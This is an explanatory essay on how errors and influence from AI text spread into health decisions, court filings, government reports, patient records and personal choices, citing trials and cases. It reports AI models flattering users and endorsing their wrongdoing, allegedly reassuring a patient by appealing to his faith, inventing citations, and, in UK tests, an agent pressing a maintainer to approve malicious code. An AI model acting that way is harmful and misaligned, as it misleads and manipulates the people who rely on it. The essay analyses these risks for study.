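Reporters could reconstruct what happened to Wan because they had her messages. In most cases, nobody but the user and the AI company sees the conversation. According to Independent en Español's *Revelan la aterradora razón por la que pedir consejos de salud*, Kaicheng Yang of Binghamton University and colleagues argue in a 2026 *Nature Health* paper, *The invisible risks of AI-generated health information*, that this hides harm from the people who could detect and correct it.

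They argue that a chatbot's advice leaves no record outside the company's platform. A doctor's advice goes into a chart, and harmful effects of a drug can go into a reporting system, as Digital Trends explains. A person harmed by a chatbot's advice has nowhere to report it, and independent researchers can't measure how often this happens. In the bromide case, the man could not recover his conversation, according to 24 Chasa's *Учени сигнализират*, so he could not show his doctors the chatbot's answer.

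Generated code is easier to trace than instructions that a person carries out, at least in public projects that record every change. A hospital that treats someone for bromide poisoning will record the bromide but may have no reason to ask where the patient got the idea of taking it. The 2025 case became public only because the man eventually mentioned ChatGPT and his doctors published a report.

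Even a large number of injuries from AI health advice could go unnoticed. About a third of adults had used AI for health information or advice as of March 2026, according to a poll cited by DeVerna and colleagues. Suppose 50 million people each ask one health question a week, and one answer in a million leads to a serious injury. That makes 50 injuries a week, or 2,600 a year. They would involve different substances and illnesses and be spread across different hospitals, so few doctors would see two of them. DeVerna and colleagues also point out that a public health agency can check a few leaflets before releasing them but can't check millions of personalised messages, so a subtle error can reach a very large audience before any editor or clinician sees it.

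The argument shows that harm is hard to count, but not that it is common. The same lack of records also hides benefits. If a chatbot persuades someone with chest pain to go to hospital in time, the medical chart will describe the heart attack but probably won't mention the chatbot. We would expect only a handful of published cases if serious harm were rare, but also if it were common and almost never traced. Outside researchers can test how often answers are flawed, but they can't observe how many people act on those answers in everyday life or how much harm results.

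Yang and colleagues want AI companies to give users access to their health conversations and to build a system for flagging and investigating harmful advice. They also want outside monitoring, because they don't trust companies to look for harm that could cost them money. Access to the conversations would have helped the doctors in the bromide case. A reporting system would do more to reveal patterns, but it would still undercount slow effects because it would only capture harm that somebody notices and connects to a chatbot. Outside monitoring could cover conversations that nobody reports, but it would expose sensitive ones unless the monitors protected people's identities.

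The researchers also suggest holding AI companies liable for malpractice, as doctors are. OpenAI's terms currently place the responsibility largely on the user. When Live Science asked about the bromide case for *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*, the company pointed to terms that say its services are not intended for diagnosis or treatment. Liability would give companies a reason to prevent harm, but a patient would still need a record of the conversation to prove a claim.

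### What instructions fail to transfer

The need for skill and materials makes ordinary procedures less reliable, but it also limits what someone with harmful intentions can do with accurate instructions. Each step adds a chance of failure. If a beginner following a 20-step procedure has an independent 95% chance of getting each step right, she completes it only 36% of the time (0.95^20). Someone with a 99% chance at each step, using the same instructions, completes it 82% of the time.

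In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report a randomised trial of how much AI models help beginners in biology. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Half of them could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block hazardous answers. The others could use the internet but no AI tools. Everyone received goals but no protocols, and had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

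Only four of the 77 people with access to models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). With so few successes, the estimated effect is very uncertain. The 95% interval for the ratio of the first rate to the second runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have greatly reduced the chance of completing the sequence or more than doubled it. In a companion survey, biologists and experienced forecasters had predicted completion rates of 27% with models and 12% without.

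Results on the separate tasks were more favourable to the models. In the cell culture task, which involves keeping living cells growing, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group. This difference fell just short of statistical significance overall, but it was significant among participants who attended nearly every session. The group with models also succeeded about six days sooner on average. The researchers divided the four tasks after the first into 22 steps, and a larger share of the group with models completed each step in all but one case.

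Because so few people finished, the researchers pooled results from all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that access to a model made success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval is consistent with no effect or even a moderate reduction in success, but it makes a threefold improvement unlikely. The 5.2% and 6.6% figures are not proof that models give no help.

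The comparison group had no model but could read articles and watch videos, so the trial measured only what a model adds to the internet, not everything people can learn from instructions. More than half of that group taught themselves to keep cells growing, a task that Hong and colleagues had expected to be hard to learn without a teacher.

Part of the difficulty seems to come from using text. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. A video can show how to handle a sample without contaminating it, or what healthy cells look like, while a written answer has to describe these things to someone who has never seen them. Participants could upload photographs for the models to assess, but 40% of those with access to models never did.

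The models also often gave incorrect genetic sequences or recommended the wrong materials. The group using them submitted its first requests for materials sooner, but asked for the right ones about as often as the other group. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know enough to recognise a wrong answer or ask a useful follow-up question. This second limit is less dependable than the first, because a newer model may answer more accurately and explain its mistakes better while still being restricted to text.

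The trial was easier than real life in some ways, because the researchers supplied a working laboratory and all the materials and split the process into tasks that participants never had to combine. It was harder in other ways, because participants worked four hours a day, could not study the subject at home, and had only eight weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against using the results as a worst-case estimate, since both models and people's skill in using them have been improving.

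### Why experienced teams may gain more

In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced people who want to cause harm, which may seem to contradict the trial. It also judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. Both judgments appear in the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a document about the models' abilities and risks.

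Both conclusions can be true, because the trial tested beginners using models from mid-2025, while Anthropic was considering capable groups and a model released about a year later. A lack of safeguards can't explain the difference, because the trial also switched off the safety classifiers. The evidence differs too, since Hong and colleagues counted how many participants completed laboratory tasks, whereas Anthropic made an overall judgement about its own product. Mythos 5 can also work as an agent, so Anthropic's judgement doesn't show how much the model could contribute through text alone.

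How much a better plan helps depends on a person's resources. Suppose a difficult laboratory project succeeds only if the plan is sound, the materials are right and people do the work properly, and suppose these are independent. Without a model, a beginner might have a 30% chance of a sound plan, a 50% chance of the right materials and a 10% chance of doing the work properly, which gives a 1.5% chance of success. If a model raises the chance of a sound plan to 90%, the chance of success rises to 4.5%.

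An experienced, well-funded team might start with the same 30% chance of a sound plan for an unfamiliar project, but a 95% chance of getting the right materials and a 90% chance of doing the work properly. The same model would raise the team's chance of success from about 26% to 77%. The chance of success triples in both cases, but the beginner gains 3 percentage points and the team gains 51. In a trial with 77 beginners in each group, we would expect about one success without the model and three or four with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

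## Documents that enter records and other people's work

The man who replaced his salt with bromide chose the plan, followed it and became ill. With documents, different people usually fill these roles. A lawyer approves a brief, a judge acts on it, and the client loses the case. Neither the judge nor the client saw the conversation that produced the brief, and they may not know that a model wrote any of it. They may also check it less carefully because a lawyer signed it, even if the lawyer only skimmed it.

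### From a draft to a decision

Suppose a consultant is writing a report for a town council on whether to keep its evening buses. She asks a model for a paragraph on who uses them, and the answer cites a nonexistent 2021 survey in which 70% of evening passengers owned a car. She knows a model wrote the sentence and could look for the survey, but the figure sounds plausible and the report is due that afternoon.

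For example, a consultant might use a model to draft part of a report for a council. Her director reads a finished page with a footnote, can't tell the model's sentences from hers, and signs the report. The council publishes it. An officer in a neighbouring town then repeats one of the model's claims in a briefing, writing that, according to the consultants, 70% of evening passengers own a car. The town's councillors read the briefing and cancel the last three buses.

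The false figure gets harder to catch each time a new document cites it. The consultant could have caught it by searching for the survey and finding nothing. Someone who checks the officer's footnote will find a real firm's report with the figure on the cited page, and would have to check the report's own footnote too to discover the error. Corrections don't easily reach later documents either. The consultants can replace the report on the council's website, but the officer's briefing will still contain the number.

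Extra reviewers therefore add less protection than we might expect. If the consultant, the director and the officer each had an independent 40% chance of catching the false figure, it would get past all three only 22% of the time (0.6^3). If the director and the officer checked only that the figure had a footnote, it would get through 60% of the time.

### Invented precedents in court filings

Courts keep the best record of this kind of error, because lawyers argue by citing earlier decisions and their opponents have a reason to look those decisions up. Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on material invented by AI. It grew from 149 cases in June 2025 to 690 in mid-December (eDiscovery Today, *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot*, 2025) and 2,334 by 23 November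 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026). Lee, a barrister, keeps a separate list for the UK, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), which also includes suspected cases.

The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline. In 2023 the claimant's lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the court and the airline's lawyers questioned the citations, the claimant's lawyers submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. According to Charlotin, the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to each judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion.

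The client fared much worse in *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a trademark case in New York. Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) reports that 14 of the 60 cases in the defence lawyer's brief did not exist. He had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. He kept filing invented cases after the court warned him, and in February 2026 the judge entered a default judgment, so his client lost without a trial. In October she ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs. The lawyers in both cases relied on AI to confirm what AI had written, as Bowen Wan did when she took her doubts back to ChatGPT.

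Most cases end less severely. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed the database in October 2026 and found that, of 1,492 US entries, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved a lawyer. Of the 587, 116 recorded a professional sanction, and the median payment, where there was one, was $3,000. The largest payment by a lawyer's side was about $110,000, in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. The court in that case objected to a correction that deleted the invented cases but kept the statements of law they had supposedly supported, which would have left readers with false claims and no citations to check.

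Even a judge who investigates a filing often doesn't learn where the text came from. By Vaquill's count, 466 of the database's 587 entries (79%) list the AI tool as "Implied" or "Unidentified".

The number of new cases seems to be falling. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Damien Charlotin, who maintains the database, mostly credits better models. Lawyers probably aren't using AI less, at least not young ones. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates at law firms said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier.

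Part of the fall may come from delays in finding cases. The database grew by 879 cases between 17 May and 23 November, while the quarterly figures imply only about 700 decisions in that period. The rest were probably older decisions that Charlotin found late, so the figures for recent quarters will probably rise as well.

Charlotin doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered. That seems right for invented citations, given how many documents lawyers file, but the database contains only errors that a court noticed. An invented case is fairly easy to notice because a search for it finds nothing, while a false description of a real case takes longer to notice because somebody has to read the case. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports an analysis of 3,609 errors, of which 53% were invented citations, 26% were misdescribed cases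 and 20% were false quotations. The true share of misdescribed cases is probably higher, since more of them will have escaped notice.

### A government report corrected twice

No opponent is paid to find fault with a consultancy report. In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the computer system it used to penalise welfare recipients. According to Austaxpolicy, one question was whether the rules in the software could be traced to the law. The question was urgent because the Commonwealth Ombudsman had found that agencies had cancelled people's payments unlawfully.

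Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) published Deloitte's report in July 2025. The report cited academic papers that do not exist and contained a fabricated quotation from a federal court judgment (Fortune, 2025). Neither Deloitte nor the department corrected these errors before publication. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, noticed them and alerted the press. The Department of Finance raised the matter with Deloitte on 25 August, three days after the first newspaper article.

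Government documents show that one suspect reference had already spread. In correspondence that DEWR later released, a journalist asked about several works attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, including a book about the welfare agency Centrelink. An early copy of DEWR's *Independent Review of Targeted Compliance Framework*, a separate statement that Deloitte wrote for the same review, cites in a footnote a Crawford book whose title begins with the same words. A reader who found the book in both documents might have thought that one confirmed the other.

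The corrected report came out on 3 October 2025, but saved copies of the July version still contain the invented references. The new version's methodology section disclosed that Deloitte had used a tool based on GPT-4o (*Deloitte AI report*, 2025). Deloitte refunded just over A$97,000 of a contract worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive. DEWR's web page for the report, *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), records further corrections on 3 February 2026.

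It is unclear whether any official relied on those references when making a decision. A court normally names the earlier cases it relied on, but a department can change a policy after reading a report without recording which parts it relied on. The government's refund for the faulty report is weak evidence about any harm to welfare recipients.

### False lines in a patient's record

Many people read a hospital record over the years, and some hospitals now have models read it too. In a study published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in January 2026, Mahmud Omar and colleagues measured how often language models accept false medical claims. They tested 20 models with more than 3.4 million prompts, and the models accepted roughly one false claim in three, according to Live Science's *'Rectal garlic insertion for immune support'*.

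The claims came from health myths on internet forums, short clinical scenarios that doctors had checked, and real hospital discharge notes. Doctors had inserted one false recommendation into each note. An example in Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk. Dennstädt's *Medical False Statements* reports that, given neutral prompts, the models accepted 8.9% of the false claims from the forums and 46.1% of those in the discharge notes.

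Clinical wording probably explains some of this difference, but the two sets also contained different claims. Live Science wrongly says that the researchers presented the exact same claim in both styles. The models' training data may have included many articles debunking a popular myth about garlic and none about a recommendation that a doctor had just made up. The models also accepted few of the false claims in the clinical scenarios, which suggests that medical language alone was not enough to make them accept a claim. The evidence on the effect of authority is better because the researchers tested the same claims with and without it. The models accepted more of them when the prompt said that a senior clinician had confirmed them.

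These rates are too old to describe the leading models of late 2026. GPT-4o did best, accepting 10.6% of the false claims, while several weaker models accepted more than 60%. Newer models may do better, but a hospital that runs a small model on its own computers to protect patients' privacy could still see rates closer to the high end.

Suppose one model drafts a discharge note from a recording of a consultation and wrongly adds that the patient should stop taking her blood thinner. A tired doctor signs it. Two months later, a second model summarises her file for an emergency doctor at another hospital. The false line appears in a genuine signed note, in clinical language, among true statements. To catch the error, the second model would have to question a signed instruction, and it may have no other document to compare it with.

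The second model's task also makes the error harder to catch. Omar and colleagues asked models to look for false information, and the models still missed nearly half of it in the discharge notes. A hospital usually asks for a summary, and an accurate summary of this note would include the instruction to stop the drug, so making models more faithful to their sources would not help. The emergency doctor would need the summary to show which note the instruction came from and whether anything else in the file supports it.

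Copying can also make an error look confirmed. If the patient's family doctor pastes the summary into her own notes, the instruction now appears in three documents. A later reader, human or model, may treat them as three independent sources that agree. Someone who discovers the error has to find and correct all three.

The study tested only whether models accept false claims. It did not follow those claims through a chain of documents or to a patient, so it doesn't show how often a second model's summary leads to the wrong treatment. A doctor who knows the patient, or asks her what she takes, may catch the error.

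### Text that no person reads

Even after a person reads a model's answer, the text may reach software that acts on it without anyone else reading it. For example, a ward manager might ask a model how many beds she will need next month. The model answers "about 42, if the new unit opens on time", and she types 42 into a spreadsheet. A formula turns the number into a staffing request, and another program books the nurses. The model's output went only to a person, as a text-only restriction requires, but the cell holds only a number, so nobody will see the condition about the new unit again.

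Summaries lose information in a similar way. If one model shortens a report and leaves out a caveat, a second model that receives only the summary can't restore it. If the first model's output goes to the second automatically, the system is no longer restricted to text in the sense used here.

In *Never the Number*, Wu (2026) uses the term "fact-consumed" for systems whose answers people or programs act on without being able to check how they were produced. The user might be a manager who asks for last week's sales but can't read the database query, or an agent that acts on a figure no person has reviewed. If such a system is right 85% of the time and gives no sign of which answers are wrong, its users have to trust all of them or none.

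### A design that never returns a generated value

Wu proposes that, in these systems, a component that can make things up should be allowed to influence which question the system answers, but never which value it returns. Wu led a team at Apple that built such a system for sales staff, and it ran for about two years.

A manager might type "phone sales", and a language model prompts her for missing details, such as the city and the date. Ordinary software without a language model then compares her request with a few thousand question templates prewritten by people. If one fits, the system shows her the full question in plain words for her to confirm. Fixed rules turn the confirmed question into a database query, and the database calculates the answer. The same question always produces the same query, so anyone can later work out where a number came from.

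If no template fits, the system declines and suggests questions it can answer. It can also detect requests that have no single right answer. In one of Wu's examples, a user asks for sales in two classes of store, but some stores belong to both. A model that writes its own query might add the two totals, counting those stores twice, and return a plausible number. Wu's system instead asks the user to choose one class at a time.

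This protection has limits. People may confirm a question without reading it properly. If a template uses the wrong column, everyone who uses the template will get a wrong number with no warning. If the model helps word the reply, it could miscopy the number unless the software inserts it. The database may also be wrong. If a patient's record contains the false instruction about her blood thinner, the system will return it word for word.

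The main drawback is limited coverage. People must write and maintain every template, and the system rejects any question they did not foresee, including many the database could answer. Users also spend extra time answering follow-up questions and confirming what they meant. Wu recommends the design only when users can't check the query, their questions follow a few repeated patterns, and a wrong answer would do more harm than a refusal. It would hinder an analyst who is investigating something new and can read the queries herself.

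The rule could still prevent some of the errors in court filings. A model could suggest which case to cite, and software could copy the case's name and any quotation from a database of real decisions. In principle this would remove the invented citations and false quotations, which made up 73% of the errors in the analysis that Legal Reader reports. It would not stop the model from misdescribing real cases, because no database holds the correct description of a case for every argument.

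Having the model search real decisions before it answers is a weaker safeguard, because the model still writes the citation. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found invented or false material in 17% to 33% of answers from legal research tools that work this way. The free tools that Hicks describes check a finished draft against court records, which helps only if the author remembers to use them.

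Nobody has tested whether Wu's design leads people to act on fewer wrong answers. Wu acknowledges this and suggests putting the same questions to both kinds of system and counting how many errors users notice. The account of the Apple system also gives no figures on accuracy or use. Wu's team eventually began replacing that system with an agent that writes its own queries and could handle a wider range of questions. The database still did the arithmetic, but a badly chosen query could once again return a wrong number that looked right.

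## Advice that changes what people decide

Wu's design can keep invented numbers out of an answer, but advice whose numbers are all correct can still mislead, for example by leaving out something the reader needs to know.

### How accurate advice changes a decision

Suppose a tenant whose landlord wants to raise her rent from £900 to £1,050 a month asks a model whether to pay or move out. The model answers that similar flats nearby cost £950, so moving would save her £1,200 in the first year but cost about £1,500. She stays and pays the increase. If the model had added that tenants in her area can ask a tribunal to reduce a rise that takes the rent above the market rate, she would have applied and had a good chance of paying £950 without moving. Both answers are accurate, but the first leaves out an option, and she can't notice the gap unless she already knows about the tribunal.

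The wording can influence her too. "You'd be better off staying" sounds more certain than the estimate behind it, since the difference is only £300 and the cost of moving is a guess. If the answer also praises her for avoiding a fight with her landlord, she may be less inclined to start one. If she asks another question about her budget every week, each new answer may use the £1,050 as a fixed figure, giving her less and less reason to reconsider it.

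This can happen without the model having a misaligned aim. It may have left out the tribunal because she asked about two other options and it compared only those.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared how far AI and skilled humans can change people's views in a written conversation. They ran four preregistered experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, each participant rated a position on UK policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or a human without being told which, and then rated the position again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

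The debaters were the strongest human group. All 56 had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics they expected to argue best, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI systems still outperformed them, as they did every other group.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion they produced | AI's lead over them |
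|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

These figures are average movements on a 100-point scale, so a 4.6-point lead doesn't mean that 4.6% more people changed sides. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% across the human groups.

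Forty-three of the debaters practised for about eight hours with a tool that let them argue with the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They improved by about one point, which could be chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human message length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Before that, the AI had written 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters had written about 54 words and taken about 95 seconds.

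The slower AI also made fewer factual claims, about 12 per conversation instead of 37. Across all the human and AI groups, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, and it was a better predictor than the number of words. But the 89% figure compares only 13 group averages, and the speed limit changed length and timing as well as the number of claims, so the experiment doesn't prove that claims were the cause. A more emphatic style doesn't seem to explain the AI's lead, because the AI used fewer words like "completely" than the human persuaders did, though it also hedged less.

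Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and participants' suspicion that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what the partner said was wrong. A persuader can also do without false claims, since most policy questions have plenty of true claims for one side. A participant who reads 37 of them may never learn what the other side would say.

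For the fourth experiment, the researchers recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity Save the Children. Participants exchanged messages with a canvasser or with Claude Opus 4.6, typically for ten minutes, and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. That ratio is quite uncertain because the 95% interval for the canvassers' effect runs from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The difference of 14.7 pence between the AI and the canvassers is more certain, with an interval from 11.3 to 18.1 pence. More people gave after talking to the AI, and those who gave donated larger amounts.

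Most of the effect on opinions didn't last. When 2,782 participants rated the positions again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Participants in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months after the first, and neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

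All four experiments used text conversations, so they apply more directly to a text-only restriction than most of the evidence on generated code does. But the researchers told the AI systems to persuade and gave them a strategy that had worked well before. The results show what a model can do when someone gives it a side to argue, which an ordinary request for advice doesn't do.

### Flattery and its effect on conflicts

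A person who asks for advice often has a preferred answer already, and a model can strengthen it just by agreeing. Sycophancy is agreeing with users or flattering them regardless of merit. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2026) tested 11 models on material that included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum users had judged the writer to be in the wrong in all of these posts, but the models endorsed the writer's behaviour in 51% of them. The models included GPT-4o and others of its generation, so the rate for current models could be quite different.

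Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people to test the effects of such replies. In the most realistic one, 800 participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight turns with a model set up to be either sycophantic or critical. People who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or do something else to repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, where participants only imagined being in a conflict and read a single reply.

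Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the conflict. In these letters, 75% of those who had received critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received sycophantic ones. Writing a letter is closer to a real choice than giving a rating, but this analysis was exploratory, and the experiments didn't track whether participants later made up with the other person.

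It is also unclear how much of the difference comes from flattery, because participants received either approval or disapproval, and no group received neutral advice. Some of the gap may come from critical replies making people more apologetic. A neutral group would have been hard to create, because people often read neutral replies as approval.

Labelling advice as AI-written probably wouldn't help much. In one experiment, researchers gave everyone AI-written replies but told some participants that a person had written them. People who thought the reply came from an AI trusted it less, but sycophancy affected their judgement about as much as it did for those who thought a person wrote it.

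Part of the reason may be that sycophantic replies don't always sound flattering. Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) reports that participants rated the two kinds of model as equally objective. In one example, a user had pretended to their girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed. The model attributed this to "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics of your relationship", which contains little that a reader could check. Sycophantic replies were also less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider that person's point of view, so here too some of the influence may come from what the answer leaves out.

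Participants liked the sycophantic replies better and were about 13% more inclined to return to the same source with similar questions. Training may make sycophancy more common, since developers often adjust models to produce answers that users rate highly.

### How correct medical advice gets lost

Persuasive models are not necessarily good at giving people the right answer. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 1,298 people in the UK. Participants read descriptions of everyday medical situations, such as a sudden severe headache. They named conditions that might explain the symptoms and decided what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Doctors had already agreed on the right course of action for each case.

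The researchers gave three groups a chatbot based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The fourth group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which for most people was a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. (Command R+ also searched the web, so only the other two fit a strict text-only restriction.)

Working directly from the case descriptions, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%. People without chatbots chose the right course of action about as often as the chatbot users, but their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. If a third of the chatbot users named one, about 47% of the other group did.

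The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, averaged over the three models. When they didn't, it was often because people hadn't described all the symptoms. The researchers read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 began with incomplete information. Participants later added more information in only seven of those 16.

Participants also left out correct answers that the chatbot had given them. On average, the chatbot suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were right. Participants then listed 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were right, only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. One participant explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

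Small differences in wording also mattered. Two people sent very similar messages describing symptoms of bleeding around the brain. One was told to seek emergency care, which was correct, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

These results may not hold for newer models, which may ask better questions than those tested in the 2024 trial, which companies have since replaced. The participants were not ill, and someone with real chest pain might describe it more fully, or might be too frightened to. The gap was also much smaller for choosing a course of action, which matters most to a patient, than for naming the condition. Bean and colleagues think it is unclear whether better models would help real users or just widen the gap between how well a model does alone and how well people do with its help.

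### Why both results can be true

AI can out-argue world champions but can't reliably help someone work out that she has gallstones, a task that makes different demands. Extra claims help a persuader, since any of several dozen might move the reader in the chosen direction. A medical adviser needs information that only the patient has, and the patient then has to pick the right suggestion, so extra claims may give her more wrong answers to choose from.

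The two sets of experiments also used different models and instructions, so they can't be compared directly. Even so, the medical trial is poor evidence that people resist what chatbots write. Nudging all users toward staying at home wouldn't require a model to have information about their symptoms, or users to pick the correct diagnosis from a list.

### A lawsuit over reassurance

In July 2026 Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, sued OpenAI over his year of conversations with ChatGPT. According to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*, he alleges that ChatGPT treated his dizziness and unstable blood pressure as fairly minor, advised him to stay in his recliner, and suggested waiting for eight to ten more episodes before considering the problem serious. A couple of weeks after the alleged advice, in July 2025, he had a massive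 pulmonary embolism, in which blood clots block arteries in the lungs.

According to Legal Newsline's *Pastor says ChatGPT medical advice nearly killed him*, Winters first asked ChatGPT about subjects such as geography and biblical studies, and gradually came to rely on it for his health. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT stored details of his faith and used them to reassure him. When he asked about groin pain on the morning of the embolism, its reply allegedly included "God did not design your body to endlessly fail".

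These are one side's claims, and they leave the cause unclear. The complaint attributes the embolism to weeks of sitting still, which would mean the advice helped cause it. But Winters has also said he had symptoms of an embolism for six weeks, so the advice may instead have delayed treatment for clots he already had. OpenAI responded that it is misguided to blame chatbots alone for such mishaps.

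If the allegations are accurate, the case involves several influences that the experiments studied one at a time. The replies presented staying at home as a reasonable option and appealed to what Winters already believed, and he kept coming back. The experiments don't show how these influences combine over a year. Hackenburg and colleagues list repeated conversations as a question for future research.

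### From small donations to high-stakes acts

The donation experiment shows that a short text conversation can change what people do with real money, not just what they tell a researcher. Earlier work cited by Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be unrelated, so an experiment on opinions alone would be weak evidence about how people act.

But the money was a £1 bonus that participants had just received, and the cause was a well-known charity. We can't conclude that someone who gives away an extra 21 pence of a pound would give away an extra £21,000 of £100,000 in savings. People usually take longer over large decisions and discuss them with others, and they have stronger reasons to look for what an answer left out. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the effect may differ when more is at stake.

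The effect fades over time, which is reassuring mainly for acts that come much later, such as a vote six months after a conversation. Fading offers little protection if someone transfers her savings or stops taking a medicine the same evening. The researchers acknowledge that paid participants may also give more attention to a stranger's arguments than most people would. But someone who asks a chatbot whether to stop her medicine has started the conversation herself and may stay in it for hours.

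Experiments of this size would also miss rare disasters. About 1,500 people talked to the AI in the donation experiment. If one user in 100,000 is seriously harmed by following persuasive but bad advice, a similar study would probably not include any cases. Researchers can't ethically try to persuade people to do something dangerous, so evidence about the most serious acts will probably keep coming from lawsuits and medical reports, which have no comparison group.

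A model can sometimes get what it needs, such as a password or a signature, by requesting it, without changing anyone's opinion. A model restricted to text can make that request only to the person reading its answers, whereas an agent can contact strangers. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) describes a test, disclosed by the UK's AI Security Institute in August 2026, in which an agent with internet access pressed the maintainer of an open-source project to approve malicious code. The maintainer refused.

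## How often people catch a bad output

A text-only restriction relies on every reader to catch and refuse bad outputs, as the maintainer did with the malicious code. The share of flaws that readers miss is one of the factors multiplied to get expected harm. That share is hard to measure in ordinary life because nobody records a flaw they didn't notice, so researchers plant errors and see how people respond.

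### Four reasons a reader misses a flaw

People show automation bias when they accept output that their own check would have rejected. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, traces the idea to research on pilots and other people in aviation. *Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in infectious disease medicine, quotes Skitka and colleagues' early explanation that an automated cue makes people less likely to put effort into looking for other information. On this account, people accept the machine's answer without working out their own to compare it with.

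Suppose an accountant uses a model to draft letters telling clients how much tax they owe, and one letter applies the wrong rule to foreign dividends. She may have no time to check it, because forty letters have to go out by five o'clock. She may lack the skill to spot the error, because she has never dealt with foreign dividends and both rules look plausible. She may have no independent source to check the letter against, only the model's own explanation. Or she may trust the model because its last 200 letters were right.

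An extra hour would help a reviewer who is short of time, but one who doesn't know the relevant rule and has nowhere to look it up would approve a faulty letter however carefully she read it. Strictly speaking, automation bias covers only mistakes missed through haste or trust, which the reviewer's own check would have caught. Experiments seldom separate haste, trust, lack of skill and lack of a source, and researchers often call the combined result automation bias.

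*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation of breast imaging decisions, found much less automation bias among residents with more training, with an odds ratio of 0.09. At that ratio, if half of the less trained residents had followed a wrong estimate, about 8% of the more trained ones would have done so. But the study had only about 20 residents. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer to an AI more as its output gets harder to verify. The evidence on time pressure is weaker. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* quotes an editorial in which Rohan Khera and colleagues predict that time pressure will make automation bias worse.

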